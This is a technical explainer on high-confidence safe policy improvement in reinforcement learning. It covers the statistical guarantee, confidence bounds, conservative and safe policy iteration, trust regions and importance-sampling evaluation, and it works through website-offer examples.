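# High-confidence safe policy improvement as an alternative to proof

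## What does it mean to accept a new policy on statistical evidence?

High-confidence safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. The methods suit situations where a policy, or way of making decisions, is already in use and has left records of its decisions and their outcomes. An algorithm searches those records for a better policy. It replaces the old policy only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of making things worse below a limit the user chose beforehand, often 5 percent.

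Thomas (2015) uses medicine as the motivating case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that formalised much of the subject. Doctors already have a treatment for a sometimes fatal disease, and an analysis of past patients may suggest a different one. Thomas would deploy the new treatment rule only if the data give high confidence that it is at least as good as the current one. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the outcome may take years to arrive in crop management or clinical tests, so a bad update can keep doing damage for just as long.

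### Policies, trajectories and expected return

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a decision-maker in an environment, to model a website that shows a visitor one offer per visit. The state is the recorded information about a user at a given visit, the action is the offer, and the reward is 1 if the user accepts the offer and 0 otherwise. A transition function gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The company doesn't know the transition function and can learn about it only from what users do.

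A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, it might show first-time visitors the finance offer with probability 0.7 and the discount with probability 0.3. A trajectory is one recorded run of states, actions and rewards, which here is the whole history of one user's visits. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by multiplying the reward at visit t by γ^(t−1), where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If each click has a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, a user who clicks on the second and fourth visits produces a return of 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. The expected return J(π) is the average return π would earn over all the users it might meet, and "performance" always means J.

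J differs from the click rate, and the difference matters when choosing what to guarantee. Theocharous and colleagues compare a car maker's site that offers a discount immediately with one that leads up to it over several visits. Suppose the immediate policy gets one click in two visits from each user and the gradual policy gets two clicks in six. The immediate policy has the higher click rate, 50 percent against 33, but the gradual one earns twice as many clicks per user because it brings people back more often.

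### The form of the guarantee

Let A be an algorithm that takes a data set D of trajectories and returns either a new policy or the answer No Solution Found, in which case the baseline policy π_b, the one now in use, stays in place. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(A(D)\ \text{is a new policy and}\ J(A(D)) < J(\pi_b) - \zeta\big) \le \delta .$$

Here δ is the failure probability and ζ is the tolerance, the largest loss relative to the baseline that the user will accept. Setting ζ to zero rules out any loss. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) uses the same two quantities in its condition. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) replaces J(π_b) − ζ with a single number chosen by the user. In its experiments, that number is an estimate of the initial policy's performance, and δ is 0.05.

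The test compares the new policy with the baseline rather than with the best possible policy, which makes it far easier to pass. An older tradition, "probably approximately correct" reinforcement learning, guarantees a policy close to the optimum after a bounded number of steps. Thomas cites a 2012 algorithm from that tradition that needs about 10^17 time steps for a small gridworld, a toy problem in which an agent moves between squares on a board. His own methods, as of 2015, produced a high-confidence improvement on a similar board after roughly 10^3 time steps.

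The randomness in the formula comes from the data. Every policy's performance, including the baseline's J(π_b), is a fixed but unknown number. But if the company collected its records again, it would get different users and a different D, and A might return a different policy or none. δ limits the share of these hypothetical repetitions that end with an unacceptable policy in use. Once the actual data have been collected, nothing random remains, and the returned policy either is or isn't worse than the baseline.

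A 95 percent lower confidence bound comes from a procedure that has a 0.95 probability of producing a number below the policy's true performance. Thomas reports that people often misunderstood this when he presented the work. He imagines a researcher who computes a bound of 0.8 for a new policy. It would be a mistake for the researcher to tell the boss that the policy will score at least 0.8 with probability 0.95.

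A more serious problem is that the guarantee does not limit the fraction of accepted policies that are bad. An algorithm that returns No Solution Found 95 percent of the time and a terrible policy the other 5 percent satisfies the guarantee at δ = 0.05, yet every policy it returns is bad. The problem also arises in less contrived cases. If a company tests 1,000 candidate policies, each on its own data, and 900 of them are worse than the baseline, up to 45 of the bad ones may pass at δ = 0.05. If 80 of the 100 good ones also pass, then 45 of the 125 accepted policies, or 36 percent, are bad, even though every test satisfies the guarantee. This fraction depends on how good the candidates were to begin with.

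Thomas and colleagues use "safe" in two ways. They call an algorithm safe if it satisfies the guarantee, which is a property of its behaviour over all the data sets it might receive. They call a policy safe if the data in hand support, with confidence 1 − δ, the claim that it clears the threshold. Calling a policy safe therefore describes someone's evidence about it, whereas whether the policy is actually good depends only on J.

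Some papers use nearly the same notation for a different guarantee. Laroche and colleagues start from a criterion in which the data are fixed and the probability is taken over the environments that remain plausible given those data. This Bayesian criterion does allow probability statements about the particular policy, but it needs a prior, a distribution over environments assumed before any data arrive, and the resulting probability is only as believable as that prior.

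### Why No Solution Found must be a permitted answer

An algorithm that always had to return a new policy could not meet its high-confidence guarantee. With only three trajectories of data, any choice among new policies is close to a guess. And if the user requires a level of performance that no policy can reach, any policy the algorithm returned would fall short. In both cases, the algorithm can meet the guarantee only by recommending no change to the current policy.

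*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) considers a set of possible models of the environment and notes that, when uncertainty makes this set large, even the baseline policy may fail the usual test for improving on itself. The paper instead compares the new policy with the baseline within each possible model, so the baseline always scores exactly zero against itself.

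An algorithm that always answers No Solution Found is also safe, but Thomas points out that it is useless and aims instead for one that is safe and often returns good policies. How often it can do so depends heavily on the data. Thomas and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. They found that their strictest test never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories, but switched directly to an optimal policy when it had 5,000.

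### A worked example with clicks

In a one-step version of the website, each visitor comes once, sees one offer and either clicks or doesn't. The return is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so J is the probability of a click. The baseline's click rate is known from long use to be 0.10. The company tries a new rule on 1,000 visits. How high should the observed click rate be before the company switches?

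Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, answers this without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. If n independent observations lie between 0 and b and have average X̄, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J \ \ge\ \bar{X} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With b = 1, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00 and the margin is about 0.0387. The company subtracts this margin from the observed rate and switches if the result is still above 0.10. An observed rate of 0.15 gives a lower bound of about 0.111, so the company adopts the new rule. An observed rate of 0.13 gives about 0.091, so the result is No Solution Found. The new rule needs at least 139 clicks to pass. This keeps the promise because a rule whose true rate is below 0.10 can pass only if its observed rate exceeds its true rate by more than the margin, and the inequality caps the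 probability of that at 5 percent.

The test often rejects rules that are better than the baseline. A rule with a true rate of 0.13 is 30 percent better, but on 1,000 visits it would fall short of 139 clicks about four times in five. More data help slowly, because the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. An observed rate of 0.13 would need 1,665 visits to pass, and an observed rate of 0.11 would need nearly 15,000. Requiring more confidence has a smaller effect. On 1,000 visits, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 widens the margin only from 0.039 to 0.048, and an observed rate of 0.15 still passes.

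Hoeffding's inequality is strict partly because it is so general. If the new rule's true rate were exactly 0.10, the chance of 139 or more clicks would be below one in ten thousand, far less than the 5 percent the user was prepared to accept. A Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as normally distributed, would give a margin of about 0.0175, small enough for the new rule to be accepted at its observed rate of 0.13. The sample average is not exactly normal here, though. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm semi-safe if it would be safe were a false but reasonable assumption like this one true.

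The example assumes that the company knows the baseline's 0.10 exactly. If that figure came from another 1,000 visits, the inequality would have to cover the difference between two averages, the margin would grow to 0.055, and even 0.15 would fail. In practice people tend to skip this correction. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), which applies such a rule to self-driving, adopts a candidate when its lower bound exceeds a plain estimate of the current policy's performance, so the stated δ doesn't account for the error in that estimate.

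The samples must also be independent. Ten visits by the same user may be related, so Theocharous and colleagues treat each user, rather than each visit, as a sample. If 1,000 users make ten visits each, undiscounted returns range from 0 to 10 and b becomes 10. The margin is then 0.39 clicks per user, or 0.039 per visit, which is the same per-visit margin as for 1,000 users who each visit once.

### What a proof would give instead

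A proof would derive, from stated axioms about the program and its environment, that this particular change is beneficial. The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a self-rewriting program, requires such a proof before it rewrites itself. The proof uses no sample of users, so it needs no δ for the chance of an unlucky draw, and its conclusion is about this one change rather than how often a procedure is right in the long run. But the axioms must be strong enough to settle the matter. For the website, they would have to describe how people respond to offers, and nobody has such axioms. The statistical test needs weaker assumptions, mainly that the observations are independent and that future visitors will behave like past ones. Either guarantee can fail if its assumptions are false.

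### Three routes to a guarantee

In the click example, somebody ran the new rule on 1,000 real visitors before knowing whether it was any good, which is rarely an option with a drug dose. The example also involved only one candidate rule and one step per visitor. Researchers have found three ways to get a guarantee in harder settings.

Conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, limits the size of each change by mixing a small share of a new policy into the current one. The share is small enough that the expected gain outweighs the harm that the shift in behaviour could do. Thomas notes that, unlike his own methods, it also guarantees a high probability of changing the current policy if that policy is far enough from the best one. However, it needs fresh data from the current policy at every round, in quantities that he found impractical.

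Thomas and colleagues instead test a candidate policy on old data, before any user is exposed to it. They reweight trajectories from earlier policies to estimate the reward it would have received, then compute a lower confidence bound from data that played no part in choosing the candidate. They return the candidate only if the bound exceeds the threshold.

Laroche and colleagues change the baseline policy only where there are enough data. Their algorithm counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. If the count is below a set number, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action, and it is free to depart from the baseline everywhere else. This requires the baseline policy itself, whereas a test against a threshold requires only a figure for the baseline's performance. On the website, if returning visitors have seen the discount only four times and the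 set number is higher, the new policy shows it to them as often as the old one did.

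## How small must a policy change be to guarantee improvement?

Policy iteration, the classical method for improving a policy, first computes the value of every state, which is the expected return from that state under the current policy π. It then switches to the greedy policy, which takes whichever action looks best in each state. The greedy policy is at least as good as π from every state if the values are exact, but it can be much worse if they are estimates. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, designed conservative policy iteration to avoid this by moving only a short way towards the greedy policy. They multiply all returns by 1 − γ, as do the figures below, so that J lies between 0 and R, the largest reward available at any one step.

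### How much a greedy update can lose

Suppose the estimate of each state's value is wrong by at most ε. The greedy policy scores an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the state it leads to. It can therefore overrate one action by γε and underrate another by γε, and end up choosing an action whose true score is 2γε below what π would have obtained. It can then make the same mistake at the next step, and at every step after that. The discounted losses add up to 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), so the only guarantee is

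$$V_{\text{greedy}}(s)\ \ge\ V_\pi(s)-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for every state } s .$$

With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the permitted loss is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a worst case, but milder versions of the problem are common. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual pattern as quick improvement in the first few rounds, after which the policy gets stuck or oscillates.

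### Advantage and the performance difference lemma

The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than what the current policy does on average. If Q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s once and following π afterwards, then

$$A_\pi(s,a)=Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s).$$

On the website from the earlier examples, the advantage of showing a returning visitor the discount is how much the expected return changes if the site shows it on this one visit and then follows the current policy, π. In every state, the average advantage of actions drawn from π is zero.

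The performance difference lemma expresses the gap between any two policies in terms of these one-step advantages. For any policy π̃,

$$J(\tilde\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\tilde\pi},\,a\sim\tilde\pi}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Here d_π̃(s) is the share of time π̃ spends in state s, with later visits discounted. To prove the lemma, run π̃ and add up the advantages it collects. The expected advantage at step t is the expectation of (1−γ)r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t). In the discounted sum, each value after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

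$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big[(1-\gamma)r_t+\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})-V_\pi(s_t)\big]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t-V_\pi(s_0).$$

The first term on the right averages to J(π̃) and the second to J(π).

The lemma is exact, but it averages over the states that the new policy visits, and nobody knows which those are before running it. Data from the current policy can only support an average over the states π visits. Kakade and Langford call this the policy advantage of a target policy π′:

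$$\mathbb{A}_\pi(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big].$$

A positive policy advantage doesn't guarantee that switching to π′ improves performance. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) gives an example with two states. In the first state, staying earns ½ per step, while leaving earns 1 once and leads permanently to the second state. In the second state, one action earns ½ per step and the other earns nothing. The current policy stays in the first state forever, so J = 0.5. The target policy π′ leaves and then takes the action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, its policy advantage is +0.05, because the current policy never visits the second state and so the target policy's choice there doesn't affect the advantage. Switching to π′ would cut J from 0.5 to 0.1.

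### The mixture update and its lower bound

Mixing a share α of the target policy into the current one gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a|s).$$

At each step, the new policy acts as π′ would with probability α and as π would otherwise. Kakade and Langford prove that

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}_\pi(\pi')-\frac{2\alpha\gamma M}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

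where M is the size of the largest expected advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state. The gain grows in proportion to α. For small α, the penalty grows in proportion to α².

The penalty is quadratic because serious harm takes two actions from π′: one that leads to a state the old policy rarely visits, and another that does badly there. Until the first action from π′, the new policy visits the same states as the old one with the same probabilities, so the policy advantage is the right average. The chance that at least one action from π′ has been taken by step t is 1 − (1−α)^t, and in those cases the expected advantage can fall short of the estimate by at most 2M. Summing over all steps gives the penalty term.

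In Kakade's two-state example, the bound equals the true change for every α and every γ, so a tighter general bound would have to use more information about the problem. At γ = 0.9, the mixture is better than the current policy when α is below 1/9 and worse when α is above 1/9.

M is usually unknown, so the algorithm replaces it with R, the most it could be. After a further simplification, the guaranteed change is

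$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}-\frac{2\alpha R}{1-\gamma}\right),\qquad\text{largest at}\quad \alpha=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R},\quad\text{where it equals}\quad\frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and a policy advantage of 0.1, the step size is α = 0.0025, so the new policy follows the target policy on one step in 400. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125, or 0.125% of R. Doubling α to 0.005 reduces the guaranteed gain to zero.

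### The algorithm and its theorem

So far the policy advantage has been an exact number. In practice the algorithm has to estimate it, and it needs two tools to do so. One is a restart distribution μ, which lets it begin a trajectory from a state drawn from μ as often as it likes. The other is a policy chooser, a learning method that returns a target policy whose policy advantage is within ε of the largest possible. (ε now measures the chooser's shortfall.) A chooser of this kind has to predict advantages well only on average over the visited states, whereas the greedy guarantee depends on the largest error anywhere. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

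1. Ask the chooser for a target policy π′.
2. Run trajectories from μ until the estimate of π′'s policy advantage is accurate to within ε/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise, subtract ε/3 from the estimate, use the result in place of 𝔸 in the formula for α, mix in that share of π′ and go back to step 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, every update improves performance, the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/ε² calls to the chooser, and no policy has a policy advantage of 2ε or more over the one it returns. The algorithm updates only when the estimated policy advantage is at least 2ε/3, so the true policy advantage is at least ε/3 and performance improves by at least (ε/3)²/8R = ε²/72R. Performance can't rise above R, so the algorithm can make at most 72R²/ε² such updates.

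For R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 7,200 calls. Allowing for estimation error also shortens the steps. If the estimated policy advantage is 0.1, the step size α falls from 0.0025 to about 0.0017, and the guaranteed gain falls from 0.00125 to about 0.00056.

### The number of trajectories per update

To get one observation of the policy advantage, the algorithm starts a trajectory from μ and follows π, stopping at each step with probability 1 − γ. In the state where it stops, it takes an action uniformly at random and then follows π again to see what return results. It multiplies that return by the number of actions n and by the difference between the probabilities that π′ and π give to the chosen action. Each observation therefore lies between −nR and nR. Kakade and Langford allow an error of ε/6 for cutting trajectories short and another ε/6 for chance. Hoeffding's inequality, spread over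 all the updates that might occur, then requires

$$k=\frac{72\,n^2R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{72R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

restarts per update. (The source file of the paper prints 36 in place of the first 72, which doesn't follow from its own version of the inequality and would halve the answer.) With R = 1, ε = 0.1, four actions and δ = 0.05, this is 115,200 × ln 288,000, or about 1.45 million restarts for each update. If the algorithm used all 7,200 updates, it would need about ten billion. Halving ε multiplies that total by almost 18, because each update needs over four times as many restarts and the limit on updates quadruples.

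The random action in each observation also matters for safety, because the theorem covers the policies that the algorithm adopts but not this action, which is chosen without regard to its consequences. This is harmless in a simulator, but in a drug trial each patient in the sample would receive one random prescription.

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues tested conservative policy iteration on a four-by-four gridworld. It needed more than 1,400 trajectories, the most their plots covered, to make a single change to the policy. They add that Kakade and Langford meant their analysis to show how the method scales to larger problems, not to guarantee safety in practice, and that it gives the number of trajectories only up to an unspecified constant. Kakade himself suggests searching over several values of α, since the worst case that determines the step size is unlikely in practice. But to keep the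 guarantee, a user would have to test each new value of α on data, which brings back the need for more sampling.

### Restarts and the real starting states

Kakade and Langford describe restarts as a weaker requirement than a full model of the environment but a much stronger one than ordinary experience, in which a system follows a single trajectory and can't go back. Restarting from any state is possible in a simulator but not in a hospital, where doctors can't return a patient to last month's condition.

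The theorem holds for any μ, including the real distribution of starting states. If the website used that distribution, every new user would count as a restart and the guarantee would apply to J itself. Kakade and Langford recommend spreading μ more evenly because important states may be hard to reach from the real start. In one of their examples, a learner moves along a chain of 50 states towards a goal at the right end. Two of its actions lead left and one leads right, so a policy that chooses at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal from the far end. Until it does, every sensible estimate of an advantage is zero, so the algorithm would stop without changing the policy.

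Spreading μ out has its own drawback, because the guarantee then covers average performance over starts drawn from μ rather than from the real starting distribution. Suppose μ gives equal weight to first-time and returning visitors, but every user actually starts as a first-time visitor. An update that adds 0.02 to the value of the returning state and takes 0.01 from the value of the first-visit state raises the average under μ by 0.005 and lowers J by 0.01. Kakade and Langford say that an update can't always improve both measures. They suggest giving the real starting distribution some weight within μ, which makes joint improvement possible, but they don't prove how often it would happen.

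The theorem also bounds how far the returned policy can fall short of the best one. The gap in J is at most 2ε/(1−γ) times a mismatch factor, which is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the returned policy visits it when started from μ. Because this factor is never below 1, the bound is at least 2 at ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, which is useless when J ranges from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require ε = 0.005 even with a perfect match, and the formula for k then gives about 855 million restarts per update. For a user who only wants to avoid making things worse, the improvement guarantee is the useful part of the theorem.

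### Safe policy iteration

Much of the caution in conservative policy iteration comes from assuming the worst about the target policy, namely that it disagrees with the current policy everywhere and that its advantages vary as widely as the rewards allow. Metelli and colleagues, extending a 2013 paper by Pirotta and others, replace these assumptions with measured quantities. Let D be the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, summed over actions and averaged over the states that π visits. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies that never agree. Let S be the span of the target's expected advantages, which is the highest in any state minus the lowest. Then

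$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma}-\alpha^2\,\frac{\gamma\,D\,S}{2(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \alpha^*=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{\gamma\,D\,S}.$$

If α* is 1 or more, the algorithm switches fully to the target policy, which conservative policy iteration never does. The guaranteed gain is never smaller than under the older bound, and it is much larger when the two policies mostly agree or the advantages vary little.

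Kakade's two-state example, where D = 2 and, at γ = 0.9, S = 0.1, shows how large the difference is. The table gives the true change in J, from a starting value of 0.5, for several ways of choosing α.

| Choice of step | α | Change in J |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 0.00125 | +0.0006 |
| Safe policy iteration | 0.028 | +0.0083 |
| Best possible step | 0.046 | +0.0095 |
| Break-even step | 0.111 | 0 |
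| Full switch to the target | 1 | −0.4 |

Safe policy iteration gets most of the available gain with a step 22 times as long, but choosing that step requires knowing S, which includes the advantage in the second state, where the current policy never goes. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that their tighter bound contains quantities that are typically unknown, and give a looser one that is easier to use. With the looser bound, the algorithm can choose a separate α for each state, or for each state and action, and leave the policy unchanged wherever the target's advantage is negative.

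Small steps are worthwhile only when the estimates are unreliable. With exact values, a full greedy step is safe, and ordinary policy iteration approaches the best policy exponentially fast. Metelli and colleagues prove a general convergence bound for both cautious methods, but it shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of updates.

### Trust regions

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks. After 100 updates, the current policy is a blend of the original policy and 100 targets, and the system has to store them all. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended Kakade and Langford's bound to any new policy, whether or not it is a mixture. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two coincide. Their bound is

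$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

L_π(π_new) is the performance the new policy would have if it visited the same states as the old one, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. When the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side is exactly J(π). An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every round therefore never lowers J, provided it knows the advantages exactly.

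Schulman and colleagues found that this version takes prohibitively small steps, and the method they tested, TRPO, departs from it in three ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence and improves L_π as much as it can within that limit. It applies the limit to the average divergence over visited states, because the maximum over all states is impractical to handle. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. Schulman and colleagues leave these errors out for simplicity, but say that the arguments Kakade and Langford used to include them would carry over.

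With these changes, the bound no longer guarantees that an update helps. Schulman and colleagues set the KL limit to 0.01 in all their robot experiments. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that no action has an advantage above 0.01 on a scale where J runs from 0 to 1. Then C is 396, and an update that reaches the limit incurs a penalty of at least 3.96, nearly four times the range of J. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a guarantee for steps that limit the average divergence, but it only bounds how much worse the policy can get, and the bound depends on the size of the step.

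TRPO nevertheless worked well. It learned to control a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker, whereas an older method with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forwards, even with its step size tuned. On a pole-balancing task small enough to test both limits, limiting the maximum divergence led to somewhat slower learning than limiting the average, but similar results. Schulman and colleagues say that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement". Their evidence is learning curves averaged over five runs, which can hide individual updates that made a policy worse.

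The same substitution appears in language model training. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound with prompts in place of states and takes the maximum divergence over all prompts, but the problem it then solves limits only the average divergence. The model's answers to a rare kind of prompt can therefore still change a lot.

### Guarantees when the values are approximate

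In a small problem, a table can hold a separate value for every state and action. Larger problems need function approximation, in which a neural network or another formula with fewer adjustable numbers computes all the values, so correcting one value changes others. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that the theory behind conservative and safe policy iteration, and behind TRPO and its successor PPO, relies on accurate values for essentially every state and action. Function approximation breaks that assumption even with unlimited data.

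Their method, reliable policy iteration, looks for an estimate that is certain to be too low, instead of one that is as close as possible. Let f_k be the present estimate of the values Q under the current policy μ_k. The next estimate f is the one farthest from f_k, among those the approximator can represent, that satisfies

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',a')\big]\ \ge\ f(s,a)\ \ge\ f_k(s,a)\quad\text{for every state and action,}$$

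where s′ is the next state and a′ the action μ_k takes there. Under the left-hand inequality, no estimate exceeds the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows. Applying it repeatedly replaces the estimates with real rewards, one step at a time, so f can never exceed the true values. The right-hand inequality prevents the estimate from falling between rounds. When the policy then switches to the greedy choice under f, the left-hand inequality still holds, and the process can continue.

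The estimates therefore give a lower bound on performance that never decreases, although the policy itself can still get worse as long as it stays above that bound. This is weaker than a guarantee of matching the baseline, because the bound may start far below the baseline's return and the user cannot set a tolerance ζ to limit the gap. A second algorithm, conservative reliable policy iteration, adds the mixture update. It chooses α by maximising a version of the performance difference lemma that allows for approximation error, and Eshwar and colleagues describe the result as the first guarantee of per-step improvement under function approximation.

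In a simulated inventory problem, reliable policy iteration learned faster and ended with better policies than approximate versions of ordinary, conservative and safe policy iteration. On a chain of states with few rewards, conservative policy iteration learned more slowly than reliable policy iteration but often found better final policies. Both algorithms use the environment's transition probabilities in their constraints, and their theorems don't account for the probability of failure when these are estimated from data. On simulated robots, methods built on the same idea learned from samples and matched or beat standard ones, and their estimates were often, but not always, below the returns the policies earned.

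## How can a new policy be judged from data collected under the old one?

Off-policy evaluation estimates J for a new policy from trajectories that a behaviour policy has already produced, whereas conservative policy iteration needs fresh data at every round and allows only short steps. The basic tool is importance sampling, which weights each recorded trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the behaviour policy.

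### Reweighting old trajectories

Suppose each user visits the website once, and the old policy shows the finance offer with probability 0.7 and the discount with probability 0.3. Ten percent of visitors click on the finance offer and 20 percent on the discount. A typical record of 1,000 visits then holds 70 clicks on the finance offer and 60 on the discount. The new policy would show the discount with probability 0.6, twice as often, so each discount click counts as 2. Each finance click counts as 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The weighted total is 120 + 40 = 160 clicks, or 0.16 per visit, which is exactly the new policy's expected click rate.

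The same idea works over many steps. The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is

$$\Pr(\tau|\pi)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where p gives the chance of each starting state, P is the transition function and H is the number of steps. The company doesn't know p or P, but they are the same whichever policy is running. They cancel when one trajectory probability is divided by the other, which leaves the importance weight

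$$w(\tau)=\frac{\Pr(\tau|\pi)}{\Pr(\tau|\pi_b)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)} .$$

The company wrote both policies, so it can compute this number exactly. Multiplying it by the recorded return R(τ) gives the importance-weighted return, whose average under the old policy (the behaviour policy π_b here) is

$$\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau|\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau|\pi)}{\Pr(\tau|\pi_b)}\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau|\pi)\,R(\tau)=J(\pi).$$

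The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated data sets. It needs no model of the environment, and it still works when the policies receive only part of the true state as input.

The cancellation requires the old policy to give some probability to every action the new one might take. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that if it doesn't, and returns can't be negative, the estimate is too low on average, because the sum leaves out every trajectory that contains an action the old policy never takes. A lower bound on the new policy's expected return is still valid, but a good policy may look bad.

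### How the weights grow with the number of steps

Suppose the old policy picks uniformly between two actions at each of ten steps, and the new policy always picks the first. Each step multiplies a trajectory's weight by 2 if the recorded action was the first and by 0 if it wasn't. A trajectory therefore has weight 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and weight 0 otherwise. The average weight is 1, as it must be, but the average squared weight is 1,024, so the variance is 1,023.

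With 1,000 recorded trajectories, there is a 38 percent chance that none matches the new policy, in which case the estimate is zero however good the policy is. If two match, the estimate is about twice what it should be. Reducing the standard error of the average weight to 0.1 requires about 102,000 trajectories, or about 105 million for a task of 20 steps.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. If no single-step ratio exceeds C, their bound on the estimation error is proportional to √(C^H/n), where n is the number of trajectories. They add that theory for unlimited data can hide the problem because it treats C^H as a constant.

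The factor stays small only when the two policies are close. If the new policy in the example chose the first action with probability 0.55 instead of 1, the variance of the weight would be 0.10 after ten steps and 1.7 after 100. Importance sampling can therefore handle long tasks only when the change of policy is modest, the same restriction conservative policy iteration began with.

### A lower bound that tolerates huge weights

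A safety test needs a lower confidence bound as well as an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which worked for single clicks, subtracts a margin proportional to b, the largest value an observation could take. For weighted returns, b can be extremely large. In Thomas and colleagues' 20-step version of Mountain Car, the largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316.

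Their solution is to cut off the upper tail. They choose a threshold c and replace each weighted return X_i with Y_i = min(X_i, c). This can only lower the average, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on J. They then apply the empirical Bernstein inequality, which Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009 and which uses the variance observed in the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

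$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar Y-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\hat\sigma_Y\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where Ȳ and σ̂_Y are the sample mean and standard deviation of the Y_i. The inequality assumes only that the trajectories are independent and the returns non-negative. The trajectories may even come from several behaviour policies.

A large c widens the margin, while a small c discards more of the average. The best value on the Mountain Car data was about 100. The inequality fails if c depends on the same observations that enter the bound, so Thomas and colleagues use a twentieth of the trajectories to choose c and compute the bound from the rest.

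They compared four inequalities on the 100,000 trajectories, whose average weighted return was 0.191. Returns were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Inequality | What drives the margin | 95% lower bound on J |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein without truncation | Largest possible value, divided by n | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Largest observed value and the whole sample distribution | 0.055 |
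| Truncated empirical Bernstein | Threshold c, divided by n, and the sample variance | 0.154 |

All four bounds are valid, but the two negative ones are useless because J can't be below zero. Anderson's inequality, from 1969, gives a usable bound but requires every trajectory to come from the same policy.

Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on a marketing simulator built from a large company's website records. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 steps, and the new one earned 0.086, or 12 percent more. The lower bound reached 0.077 with 2 million trajectories, just enough to justify switching, and 0.0803 with 5 million. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so the company could collect 2 million trajectories in days, but a hospital would never have that many patients.

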